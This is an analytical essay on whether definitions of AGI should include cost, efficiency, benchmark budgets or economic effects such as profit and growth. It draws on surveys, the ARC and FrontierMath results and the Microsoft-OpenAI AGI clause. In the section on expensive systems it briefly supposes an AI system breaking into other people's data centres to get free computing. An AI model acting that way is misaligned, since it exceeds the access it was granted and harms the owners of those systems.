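A definition of AGI with no limit on cost includes systems that nobody could use. AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that imitates a person for ten billion dollars a year. That machine would qualify, and so would one that needed the whole world's electricity to write a letter. People who say that a machine "can" do something usually mean that it can do so at an affordable cost. For example, it would be misleading to announce that a new plant could supply a city with fresh water if each glass cost a million dollars.

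This is a good argument for having some limit on cost, but it doesn't show that the limit should be a human wage. The price at which a system becomes too expensive to use is often far from the cost of employing a person. A city might pay more for desalinated water than it used to pay for river water, and a hospital might pay more than a doctor's salary for a diagnosis at three in the morning.

The argument from jobs does support using a worker's wage as the threshold. Employers compare what a machine costs with what a worker costs, so large-scale replacement begins to make sense roughly when the machine becomes cheaper. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* introduces the HLMI definition by saying that AI would have "profound social consequences" if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. A union or a labour ministry would learn much more from a forecast of when machines will undercut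 wages than from a forecast of when they will first be shown to do the work at any price.

But a lower price doesn't guarantee that machines will replace workers, since customers may want to speak to a person and workers may keep their jobs by accepting less pay. Because the surveys leave adoption aside, the HLMI date is when replacing workers could save money. Job losses might come years later, and some occupations might never see them.

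Forecasters include cost because survey respondents must all understand the event they are predicting in the same way, and comparing two bills seems more objective than judging whether a machine is "really" intelligent. This is true for a single task. An accountant with the invoices and a record of how often the machine succeeded could compare the 6,325 dollars with the 480 dollars in a minute.

For HLMI as a whole, the advantage mostly disappears. Nobody can collect invoices for every task in the economy. Full automation of labour also requires only that the machines "could be built", so some of them would not exist and would have no invoices. Any price for an unbuilt machine depends on guesses about how many copies its maker would sell. The survey results also don't suggest that respondents had one clear event in mind, since two closely related questions, both with a price clause, produced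 dates 56 to 104 years apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate, partly because the earlier dates for tasks have received far more publicity than the later ones for occupations.

### The verdict depends on place and prices

The machine that costs 100 dollars a run meets the cost condition where people earn 60 dollars an hour and fails it where they earn 6, even though the program and its answers are the same in both places. Davidson compares the machine with "a human" and the surveys compare it with "human workers", but neither specifies a country, so it isn't clear whose wages count.

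Electricity prices can have the same effect within one country. Suppose a run uses 400 kilowatt-hours and costs another 300 dollars in chips and other expenses. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run costs 320 dollars and an accepted result costs 475 dollars, just under the human's 480. At 30 cents, the run costs 420 dollars and an accepted result costs 600. Under a cost requirement, the same system would count as an AGI in a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam but not in an identical data centre in a city with expensive power.

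A defender of the cost condition can point to the oil industry, which has long used a term that depends on price. Geologists distinguish the oil in the ground from "reserves", the part that companies can extract at a profit. Reserves grow when the oil price rises, even though the amount of oil in the ground hasn't changed. The term is still useful, because people who plan refineries need to know how much oil companies can profitably extract.

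The comparison with oil is fair, but it supports having two terms. The oil industry has separate terms for oil in the ground and oil that is profitable to extract, and it estimates reserves at a stated price and date. "AGI" is used both for capability that exists and for capability that is profitable to use, and people who announce AGI rarely mention a price, a date or a country.

### AI changes the wage it has to beat

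A definition based on cost could allow for wages that drift over time, but the changes that AI itself is likely to cause are harder to allow for. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study how wages might change on the way to AGI, which they define by ability alone, as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

In their model, work consists of tasks that range from simple to complex, and machines gradually take over more complex ones. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower their pay, but it also leads the economy to accumulate more capital, such as machines and buildings, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages rise or fall depending on which process is faster. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit,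 wages collapse if machines reach it, and can begin to fall before then.

Suppose a system costs 40 dollars for each hour of work it replaces. At a wage of 30 dollars, it fails the cost condition. If earlier automation makes workers more productive and raises the wage to 50 dollars, the system passes. If wages later fall to 20 dollars, it fails again. The system would have become an AGI and then stopped being one without changing.

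This objection is limited, though, because a system that is too expensive to use doesn't lower anyone's wages. Some other, cheaper machine must have caused the collapse in this example. By then a cheaper AGI would probably exist, and few people would care whether the old one counted as AGI. Wage changes also affect the date of the *first* AGI, and this smaller effect is harder to dismiss. The first system to undercut people will arrive sooner than its own falling costs would suggest if partial automation raises wages for a few years, and later if partial automation lowers them.

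Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) leads to a stranger result. He models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and asks what people earn as computing power becomes abundant. Wages, he finds, converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. (Strictly, it is the opportunity cost, meaning what those resources could earn in their best other use.)

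Ordinary competition would tie a worker's pay to the cost of the computing that could replace her. Suppose the computing needed for an hour of accounting costs 15 dollars. No employer would pay an accountant 20 dollars for that hour. If she asked for 10 dollars, employers would compete for her until her pay rose to about 15. If the cost of the computing later fell to 7.50 dollars, her pay would fall with it.

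In such an economy the machine's cost determines the human wage, so the wage is no longer an independent standard. Davidson's condition, "no more money", is still met, since the two costs are equal. The HLMI condition is not met, because it requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, and pay for any work that people still do has fallen to match the machine's cost. Taken literally, the definition might therefore imply that HLMI has not arrived in an economy where computers can do everything and workers' share of income has shrunk almost to nothing.

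Restrepo describes a long-run outcome in a simplified economy, and pay usually adjusts slowly. Machines could undercut wages for years before the two costs met, and observers would surely declare HLMI during that time. People may also refuse to work below a certain wage, in which case machines would stay cheaper. HLMI could therefore still be useful as a near-term forecast. But Restrepo's result shows that "cheaper than a human" means little once machines can replace everyone, unless the definition specifies which wages to use for the comparison.

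### Expensive systems that would still matter

Another objection to the cost condition is that a system could transform research while costing far more than a person, but this is less obvious than it sounds. At 10,000 dollars an hour, a billion dollars buys 100,000 hours, or 50 working years. If the system is only as good and as fast as a competent scientist, a laboratory could hire 50 competent scientists for a year for a small fraction of that sum, so the system would not transform research.

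The objection depends on a system offering something people can't, and the simplest example is speed. A system might work 50 times as fast as a person and cost 500,000 dollars an hour. It would do a year of a scientist's work in one week, for 20 million dollars. Twenty copies could do a year's work of a 20-person team in the same week for 400 million dollars, which a government would readily pay for a vaccine in a pandemic. Yet if a scientist costs 200,000 dollars a year, the system would fail the cost condition by a factor of about 100, so in this case the condition gives the wrong answer for anyone who cares about the progress of science.

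A cost condition is also a poor guide to danger. A dictator might pay 20 million dollars a year for an AI analyst that never leaks secrets or refuses an order. A system that broke into other people's data centres would pay nothing for its computing, so comparing its bill with a salary would be pointless. It is therefore surprising that Open Philanthropy included human cost in its definition, since it wrote in the same footnote that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. Perhaps for that reason, it also welcomed contest entries about related concepts that had no cost condition.

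Price is a bad test of whether a system is dangerous, but it does affect the scale of the danger, because it limits how many copies can run. A million copies of the 10,000-dollar system would cost 10 billion dollars an hour, which no government could pay for long. At 10 dollars an hour each, they would cost 10 million dollars an hour, which a large company could afford for a while. A few dozen expensive systems may pose the kind of danger that a few dozen gifted spies do, but a million cheap ones could be more like a hostile country.

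An expensive system would also be a warning that cheaper ones could follow. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. A definition that excluded the system until it cost less than a worker would delay the warning until after the period when a government could prepare.

### Fixing the wage, or naming a budget

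A definition could compare the machine's cost with what people in one named country earned for the same work in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The machine that costs 200 dollars per accepted result would then always be compared with the 480 dollars of 2025, even if the going rate for the task later fell to 100. The comparison would not depend on whether AI had since raised or lowered wages, or on where the data centre's customers lived.

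Some difficulties would remain. Jobs that didn't exist in 2025 have no wage from that year, so someone would have to estimate one from similar jobs. The prices of chips and electricity would also still affect whether a system counted as AGI. A definition could hold those prices at 2025 levels too, but it would then mainly measure the amount of chips and electricity used, with the old prices serving only to combine them into one total. That is much closer to a measure of efficiency than to a measure of cost.

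A more basic drawback is that a standard fixed at the 2025 wage cannot also follow the labour market. Once the worker charges 100 dollars, a machine that costs 200 dollars passes the test without undercutting anybody. The main reason for choosing the human wage was that it shows when replacing workers starts to save money, and a 2025 wage shows this less well over time.

The other way to fix the definition is to set a fixed budget instead of comparing the machine's cost with a person's. A definition might allow up to 1,000 dollars for a task that takes a skilled person a day. The machine that costs 5,000 dollars a run would then fail, and the one that costs 100 dollars a run would pass at either wage in the example. With a budget of 10,000 dollars, both machines would pass. Any such limit would exclude a machine that uses up the world's electricity to write a letter, and that case was the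 best reason for mentioning cost at all.

Any fixed budget is arbitrary, but so is the cost of a human worker, which varies tenfold between the two wages above. The right figure also depends on the purpose. A security agency should probably choose the most that a hostile state would spend, while an accounting firm would choose something close to a salary. They don't need to agree on a figure as long as each claim of AGI includes the system's cost, as in "This system does a skilled person's day of work for 6,325 dollars." Both can then compare that cost with their own limit, which they couldn't do if they were told only that the system is AGI.

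Grace and colleagues use roughly this kind of limit for their 39 narrower tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year. That limits the effort of building a system, and a survey could also limit the cost of running it. If AI Impacts gave half of its next respondents a version of the HLMI question with both limits, it would learn how many of the years before 2042 people expect to fall between a machine that can do everything and one that can do it for less than a wage.

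## Efficiency: is using few resources part of intelligence?

A definition can count the resources a system uses, such as data, time or computing, without counting money. For example, Goertzel's measure divides performance by resources, though Legg and Hutter rejected the idea. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, and Pei Wang each developed another version.

### Chollet: learning a lot from a little

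Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things. A program can get the same skill from rules its programmers wrote or from vast amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

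Chollet writes that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill, by which he means supplying the system with information rather than spending money. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

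In simplified form, each task contributes

value × expected [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Expected" means averaged over the different ways its training might go.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the person doing the measuring cares about the task |
| Skill | The level of performance the system reaches |
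| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution that neither the system's initial knowledge nor the simplest answer to its practice examples supplies |
| Priors | The share of the solution that the system already contains at the start |
| Experience | The relevant new information it receives in practice, relative to the size of the solution |

The last three terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's measure.

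Suppose two systems learn to keep a firm's accounts equally well, with value and skill both set to 1. Each starts with priors of 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, while the slow learner needs 0.8 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Neither score would change if electricity became more expensive or bookkeepers' wages fell. Chollet's formula does not include the cost of running the system. Money could enter only through "value", if someone weighted tasks by what employers pay for them, which would be a usefulness condition. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would instead give weight to tasks that matter in human life.

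The formula doesn't include computing power either. A system that needed a century and a warehouse full of chips to learn a pattern from three examples would score the same as one that learned it from them immediately. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, and notes that using information efficiently often saves energy and reduces risk too.

These kinds of efficiency are easy to confuse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on Chollet's puzzle test ARC, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and presents this as support for his theory. But this result compares performance with cost, whereas the theory is about information, so two systems could get the same score from his formula even if one costs a thousand times as much to run as the other.

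Chollet considers general intelligence a matter of degree, so he sets no threshold for AGI. He recommends choosing a level of skill that both people and machines can reach, then comparing how much experience each needs to reach it. ARC is his attempt at a practical test. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry.

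Aguilera Briones notes that this approach makes it hard to succeed by adding training data, but warns that ARC may measure aptitude for only one kind of puzzle. This is a stronger objection to ARC than to the formula, which could be averaged over any range of tasks.

### Wang's shortage and Bach's thrift

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must have finite capacity, face new tasks at any moment with limited time for each, and accept tasks of any content. It can't rely on ready-made procedures or check every possibility, so it has to act on what its past experience suggests. A bookkeeper is in this position when an unfamiliar tax question arrives an hour before the filing deadline.

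In Wang's definition, "insufficient" means insufficient for the tasks. A data centre the size of a town could be too small for everything people ask of it, so the definition doesn't favour small or cheap systems. Wang says that in a stable environment a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent system. A payroll program, for example, uses very little computing and isn't intelligent in his sense. The 10,000-dollar system could qualify if it learned on the job and coped with deadlines.

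Wang requires only that a system try to adapt, and the attempt can fail if the future is unlike the past. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts. That seems right, since few people would call a system intelligent if its sensible adjustments almost never worked.

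Joscha Bach objects more directly to how much data and computing current AI models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

The complaint about data is close to Chollet's view, but Chollet's formula is more lenient, because it counts only information relevant to the task. Having read millions of recipes barely lowers a model's score for learning to plan delivery routes. The complaint about computing concerns a kind of efficiency that Chollet leaves optional. Bach also sets the standard above the human level. This is a reasonable goal for research, but as a condition for AGI it would exclude a machine that was exactly as compact, well-read and quick to learn as a person.

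### The lookup table

Block's imaginary lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to anything a person might type, would meet a definition based only on capability but fail one that also requires efficiency. Nobody could build the whole table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Smaller versions are possible, and Chollet describes two. One is a chatbot whose engineer wrote a reply to each expected question. The other is a program that stores a huge number of video game situations, each with a good move, and plays the move stored with the situation most like the current one. If its developers can generate unlimited practice data, the program can master the game with almost no ability to generalise.

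The full table meets a definition based only on capability, because it answers every question as well as a person would. Adding a requirement to learn might not exclude it. If the table had an entry for every possible *conversation*, its replies could reflect whatever the user had taught it earlier, so it would seem to learn.

The table scores zero under Chollet's formula despite its perfect skill. The formula multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty, which is zero because the table contains the whole solution at the start. The table also fails Wang's definition, because a system with sufficient knowledge and resources "has no need to adapt" (*A General Theory of Intelligence*).

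The table would fail both definitions even if storage were free and took up no space. Chollet's reason is that whoever wrote the answers did the thinking. He compares a hard-coded program to the paper and ink someone used to write down a proof.

Someone who only wants answers might not care about any of this, since a table that answered everything would be as useful to an employer as a mind and should worry a security agency just as much. But any table that people can build has gaps, and users need to know what happens when they reach one, which is a good practical reason to test for learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) does so with a long stream of puzzles. Some are new versions of a puzzle type that the system has already met, so a learned rule still works on them but a stored answer doesn't help.

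### Evolution and schooling were expensive too

One reply to Chollet and Bach is that it would be unfair to count a machine's training against it while ignoring what it takes to produce a capable person. Human brains are the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a bookkeeper also needs many years of upbringing and school.

The reply works against a definition that counts all the resources ever used to produce a mind. It is weaker against Chollet, who counts information, for people as well as machines. He treats schooling as experience and innate knowledge as priors. He argues that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. However much energy evolution used, it can't have given people innate knowledge of something as recent as double-entry bookkeeping.

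Wang separates evolution from intelligence and counts only adaptation within a single system's lifetime, so applying his definition to a model depends on when its lifetime begins. A developer could say that training on the internet was the model's evolution and that its lifetime began with its first job. Bach's complaint about data would then not apply under Wang's definition, because only what the model learned afterwards would matter. The new label wouldn't help the developer under Chollet's formula, which adds priors and experience together, so information counts toward the same sum whether the model got it before or after its lifetime began.

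But Chollet doesn't count innate *ways of learning* as priors, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. Applying the same exception to machines would help the developer. If reading the internet teaches a model how to learn, as well as giving it answers, the learning ability it gains shouldn't count against it. The two would be very hard to separate in a real model, so Chollet's theory doesn't settle how much of a model's training should count against it.

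### Scores that rise with spending

AI models now often do better on a task when people let them reason for longer or make more attempts, which costs more. What a model can do therefore depends on how much is spent on each task, so even someone who defines AGI by capability alone needs to specify that amount.

OpenAI's o3 preview is an early example. In December 2024, ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, tested it on 100 ARC puzzles at two levels of computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

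| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| About 172 times as much computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

If the pass mark had been 80 percent, the same model would have failed at $26 a puzzle and passed at $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so the model would have failed at both settings if it had also been required to cost no more than people. ARC Prize now requires anyone reporting a result to report efficiency as well, with cost as a provisional measure.

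Even with lots of computing, the model failed to solve about 9 percent of the puzzles in a larger public set, although people find those puzzles easy. ARC Prize also says that no amount of extra computing would have got the model's results from the older GPT-4. Spending affects how much of a model's ability a test reveals, but it can't replace an ability that the model lacks.

Price is also an unstable measure of spending. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for the same run. At $80 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the rate used for the costs in the table above, it would cost about $8,900. The later figures use the prices of other products because, as ARC Prize explains, OpenAI later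 released a different model under the name o3.

By September 2026, ARC Prize was testing models on ARC-AGI-3, which puts them in unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on the harness, the software that runs a model and manages its notes and memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 with the standard harness, and 99.9 percent for $18,817 with one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. Since the second harness produced a higher score at a lower cost, a full description of a test has to include the harness as well as the budget.

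ARC Prize measures efficiency in actions as well as dollars. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Counting actions is closer to Chollet's idea than counting dollars, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. Actions have no market price, and both people and machines can be scored on them, but the count leaves out how much computing went into each action.

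### Sixty-eight open problems and a $300 limit

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI models 68 unsolved conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. One model, Astra, solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

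Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets and some with changes to the set-up. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. That is about eleven times as much money for two and a half times as many solved problems. Epoch AI counts only the official result, 3 percent, as a score because the extra attempts followed no fixed rules. The number of attempts matters as well as the budget for each, since Astra solved conjectures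 548 and 571 only once in three tries.

A dollar limit can make a score depend on a price list, as happened with Conjecture 1. Astra disproved the conjecture during the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers had tracked its spending using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, which put the solution at $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. At the older model's prices, Astra would have scored three out of 68 for the same work.

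### Is a budget in a test a price in the definition?

Any definition of AGI by capability needs some limit on resources. A very short program could write out every possible Lean text, shortest first, and check each one. If a proof or disproof of a conjecture exists, the program will eventually find it, though that might take billions of years. With no limit on resources, this program would be a better mathematician than any human. Nobody who defines AGI by capability intends to allow unlimited resources, so they must be assuming a practical limit on computing and time. Wang is right on this point, and Legg and Hutter go too far in disregarding resources.

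A limit on resources is different from a cost condition. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so a good table of boiling points includes the air pressure, but pressure isn't part of the definition of water. Similarly, a tester can report a score together with the budget used to achieve it, and that budget doesn't have to match a wage.

A budget can also be set in tokens instead of dollars. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related set of open problems on which each model gets a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because a token can take more computing in one model than in another, but price changes can't affect the result.

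Another option is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that performance typically levels off as a model gets more time to think. Where that happens, "capability regardless of cost" can reasonably mean the level at which performance stops improving.

Nobody knows whether Astra had reached that point on the Erdős problems. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved, but only two to five on each, and Adamczewski and Bloom believe that "spending more finds more". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Without knowing the number of attempts and the computing used, outsiders can't tell how much of such a gain comes from a better model rather than a bigger budget.

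A budget makes cost part of the definition only if a system has to work within a particular sum, such as $300 a problem, to count as an AGI. Even in a test, a low limit can hide what a system can do. A system that costs $10,000 an hour could run for only 108 seconds on $300, so it would fail almost every desk job on such a test. Those failures would show only that it can't do the work for $300.

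## Profit, growth and adoption as tests of AGI

Someone still has to judge the machine's work when a definition sets a budget or a wage limit. Under an effects condition, the machine is instead tested by its results in the economy, such as profits, faster growth or lost jobs. The most famous example comes from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, though the contract no longer seems to contain it.

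### The Microsoft-OpenAI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power. The term "pre-AGI" was important because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

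That gave the two companies opposite interests, since OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" would have been little help in settling a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set a more concrete condition. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

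The figure therefore came from what OpenAI owed its investors, so a lower limit on their returns would have lowered the threshold for AGI. This makes sense as a term in a financial deal, because Microsoft would keep the technology until OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

The reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn them first. Strictly speaking, the test is therefore a forecast about the economy rather than an effects condition. Suppose customers would pay $12,000 an hour for the system that costs $10,000 an hour to run. Its developer would need to sell 50 million hours, or 25,000 full-time working years, to make $100 billion in profit. Someone would have to judge whether customers would buy that many hours. The reported wording also sets no deadline, so a product that makes $5 billion a year in profit would reach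 the total in 20 years.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, OpenAI's nonprofit board could previously have made the declaration alone. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but the passage Willison quotes doesn't include that definition.

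On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applies, Willison on the basis of those words. They are very likely right, since the new terms depend on dates and a payment cap.

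The clause may have ended for reasons other than the difficulty of defining AGI. Siegler describes it as a source of power for OpenAI, which could use it to take its technology back, and thinks OpenAI gave it up in return for Microsoft's agreement to the new terms. Because companies also trade away workable clauses, its end is only weak evidence against the definition.

### A million dollars, 10 percent growth and transformative AI

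In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis, proposed a much smaller financial test. An AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by running an online retail business. It has to find a product, deal with manufacturers and write the advertising with very little human help. Suleyman meant this to test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI, so in his view a system could pass without being an AGI.

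The test may implicitly limit cost. If running costs come out of the $100,000, a system that costs $10,000 an hour has ten hours to build a business, while one that costs $10 an hour could work for the entire period.

A system could also pass a profit test by luck. If it staked everything on a fair gamble that pays ten times the stake, it would have a one in ten chance of winning. A developer who ran 50 such attempts could expect about five successes and might publish only those. If the test required eight successes in ten attempts, all announced beforehand, a system that gambled this way would have less than one chance in two million of passing.

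Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the real benchmark for AGI was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Whether a system passes that test depends heavily on how quickly people adopt it. Suppose the world economy would grow 3 percent a year without AI, and that a new system eventually doubles what the world can produce. If adoption takes ten years, growth averages about 10.4 percent a year and the system passes. If adoption takes 30 years, growth averages about 5.4 percent and the same system fails, even though its eventual effect is just as large.

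*Transformative AI* is a broader concept, defined by effects. Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016 to describe AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists have since adopted the term. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that we may be facing the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution, and they connect this with AI that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains.

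But transformative AI doesn't have to be general. A program that could only design cheap fusion reactors might transform the economy. Generality isn't enough either, since a general system that hardly anyone used would not have that effect. AI could also transform the economy without meeting Nadella's benchmark. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that growth averaged less than 3 percent a year during the Industrial Revolution, so a second revolution at that pace would fall far short of it.

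### The case for waiting for results

Profits and growth are easier to observe than intelligence, and it is harder to fool paying customers than to game a benchmark. Economic results also depend on things that tests often miss. A system that writes good contracts in a demonstration may lose track of a negotiation that lasts for weeks, or may need so much checking that a law firm saves nothing. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) observe in *Organizing Intelligence* that current models match or exceed people in many domains while the economy has changed relatively little. Someone who judges AGI by economic results would conclude that the models still lack something important.

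That conclusion may be wrong, because the delay could also come from the businesses, laws and habits around the models. Factories may need new procedures, and hospitals may need permission, before using the models. The statistics alone can't show whether the models are weak or customers are slow to adopt them.

Companies can manipulate profits too. Suppose a company takes in $30 billion a year from a system that costs $10 billion a year to run, and spends $25 billion a year developing the next one. The system makes a yearly profit of $20 billion if the development spending is left out, or a loss of $5 billion if it is included. A threshold based on profit therefore needs a rule about which costs count, and the company has an interest in what that rule says.

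### Where results and ability come apart

The three numerical tests often disagree with each other, as well as with a capability definition:

| Case | $100 billion in profits | 10 percent world growth | $100,000 into $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very profitable program that only places adverts | Passes in time | Fails | Probably fails |
| A general system that a government keeps secret | Fails, unless ability alone is enough | Fails | Could pass if anyone let it try |
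| A general system that its maker gives away | Probably fails | May pass | May pass until competitors use it too |
| The 10,000-dollar-an-hour system | Depends on customers | Probably fails | Probably fails if it pays its own running costs |

The advertising program is a problem for the profit test because it earns money without being general. A defender of the test could require profits from many industries. That would exclude the program but make breadth part of the definition, so the profits would mainly be evidence of broad capability.

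If the maker gives its system away, anyone can run a copy, and competition pushes the price of the work it does down towards the cost of computing. The maker then earns little, even though the public gains a great deal. A profit test therefore measures market power as well as usefulness. Under such a test, a monopolist's system could count as AGI when an identical free system would not.

Regulation causes a similar difficulty. If a law bars AI from hospitals, courts and schools, an AI system earns nothing there, however good its work is. If the law were repealed, the system might earn enough to count as AGI, even though the program hadn't changed. A supporter of the product view, which defines AGI as whatever people use instead of hiring someone, could accept this. But a regulator assessing whether repeal was safe would need another way to describe what the system can do.

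A definition based on results also means that people recognise AGI late. According to Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026), the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* treats AGI as one mark on a continuous scale and expects a series of changes rather than a single dramatic moment. The report recommends tracking when progress speeds up, because otherwise people may notice the transformation only after it has happened. Late recognition was no drawback for Microsoft, which wanted to keep its licence for as long as possible, but it would be a serious problem for a government that needs several years to reform unemployment insurance.

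### Definitions that suit their makers

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mostly suit the "economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or else the beliefs of a fringe movement. They cite OpenAI's charter and the $100 billion metric. They think the vague promise of AGI helps companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability.

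The $100 billion metric fits the charge almost literally, since OpenAI took the number from its investors' returns. The charter is a weaker example, because OpenAI published it in April 2018, more than a year before Microsoft's investment, and a high bar for AGI doesn't obviously help a company that wants to claim success. Under the later clause, OpenAI stood to benefit from a low bar and Microsoft from a high one, so the threshold they agreed on was probably a compromise. Even where the charge is right, it is a reason to have someone else certify the claim, as Aguilera Briones argued about the charter, and doesn't show that the definition is bad.

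### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a deeper difficulty in 2025. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement that it has built one would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI matters because of the effects people expect it to have.
2. A definition of AGI has to refer to properties of the system itself.
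3. The link between a system's properties and its effects is loose, because the effects depend on how people design the environment around it.

If all three are true, nobody can tell when a system is released whether it will have the effects that would make it important. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully decide only in retrospect whether the system was AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for the third premise is mostly historical. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise. When machines make a task cheap, workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so a system that outperforms humans at most of today's work need not cause sudden mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning control over what happens in the world, and argue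 that no level of capability by itself makes human control impossible.

A supporter of effects conditions would reject the second premise. Nadella, for example, is content to look at growth figures. But those figures arrive late, and Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a milestone is of little use if people learn about it only after passing it. Their argument is a dilemma, since a definition based on effects identifies AGI too late for anyone to act on it, and one based on capability doesn't reveal the effects that people care about.

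The best reply is that measuring a system's abilities can be useful even if they are only loosely linked to its economic effects. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on travel, vaccines and how people behave. Doctors still measure how contagious it is in the first weeks, and officials act on the result, because a highly contagious virus is much more likely to cause one. Similarly, a government that learned that a system could do most desk jobs would have good reason to prepare, even if it could not predict how many people would lose their jobs or when.

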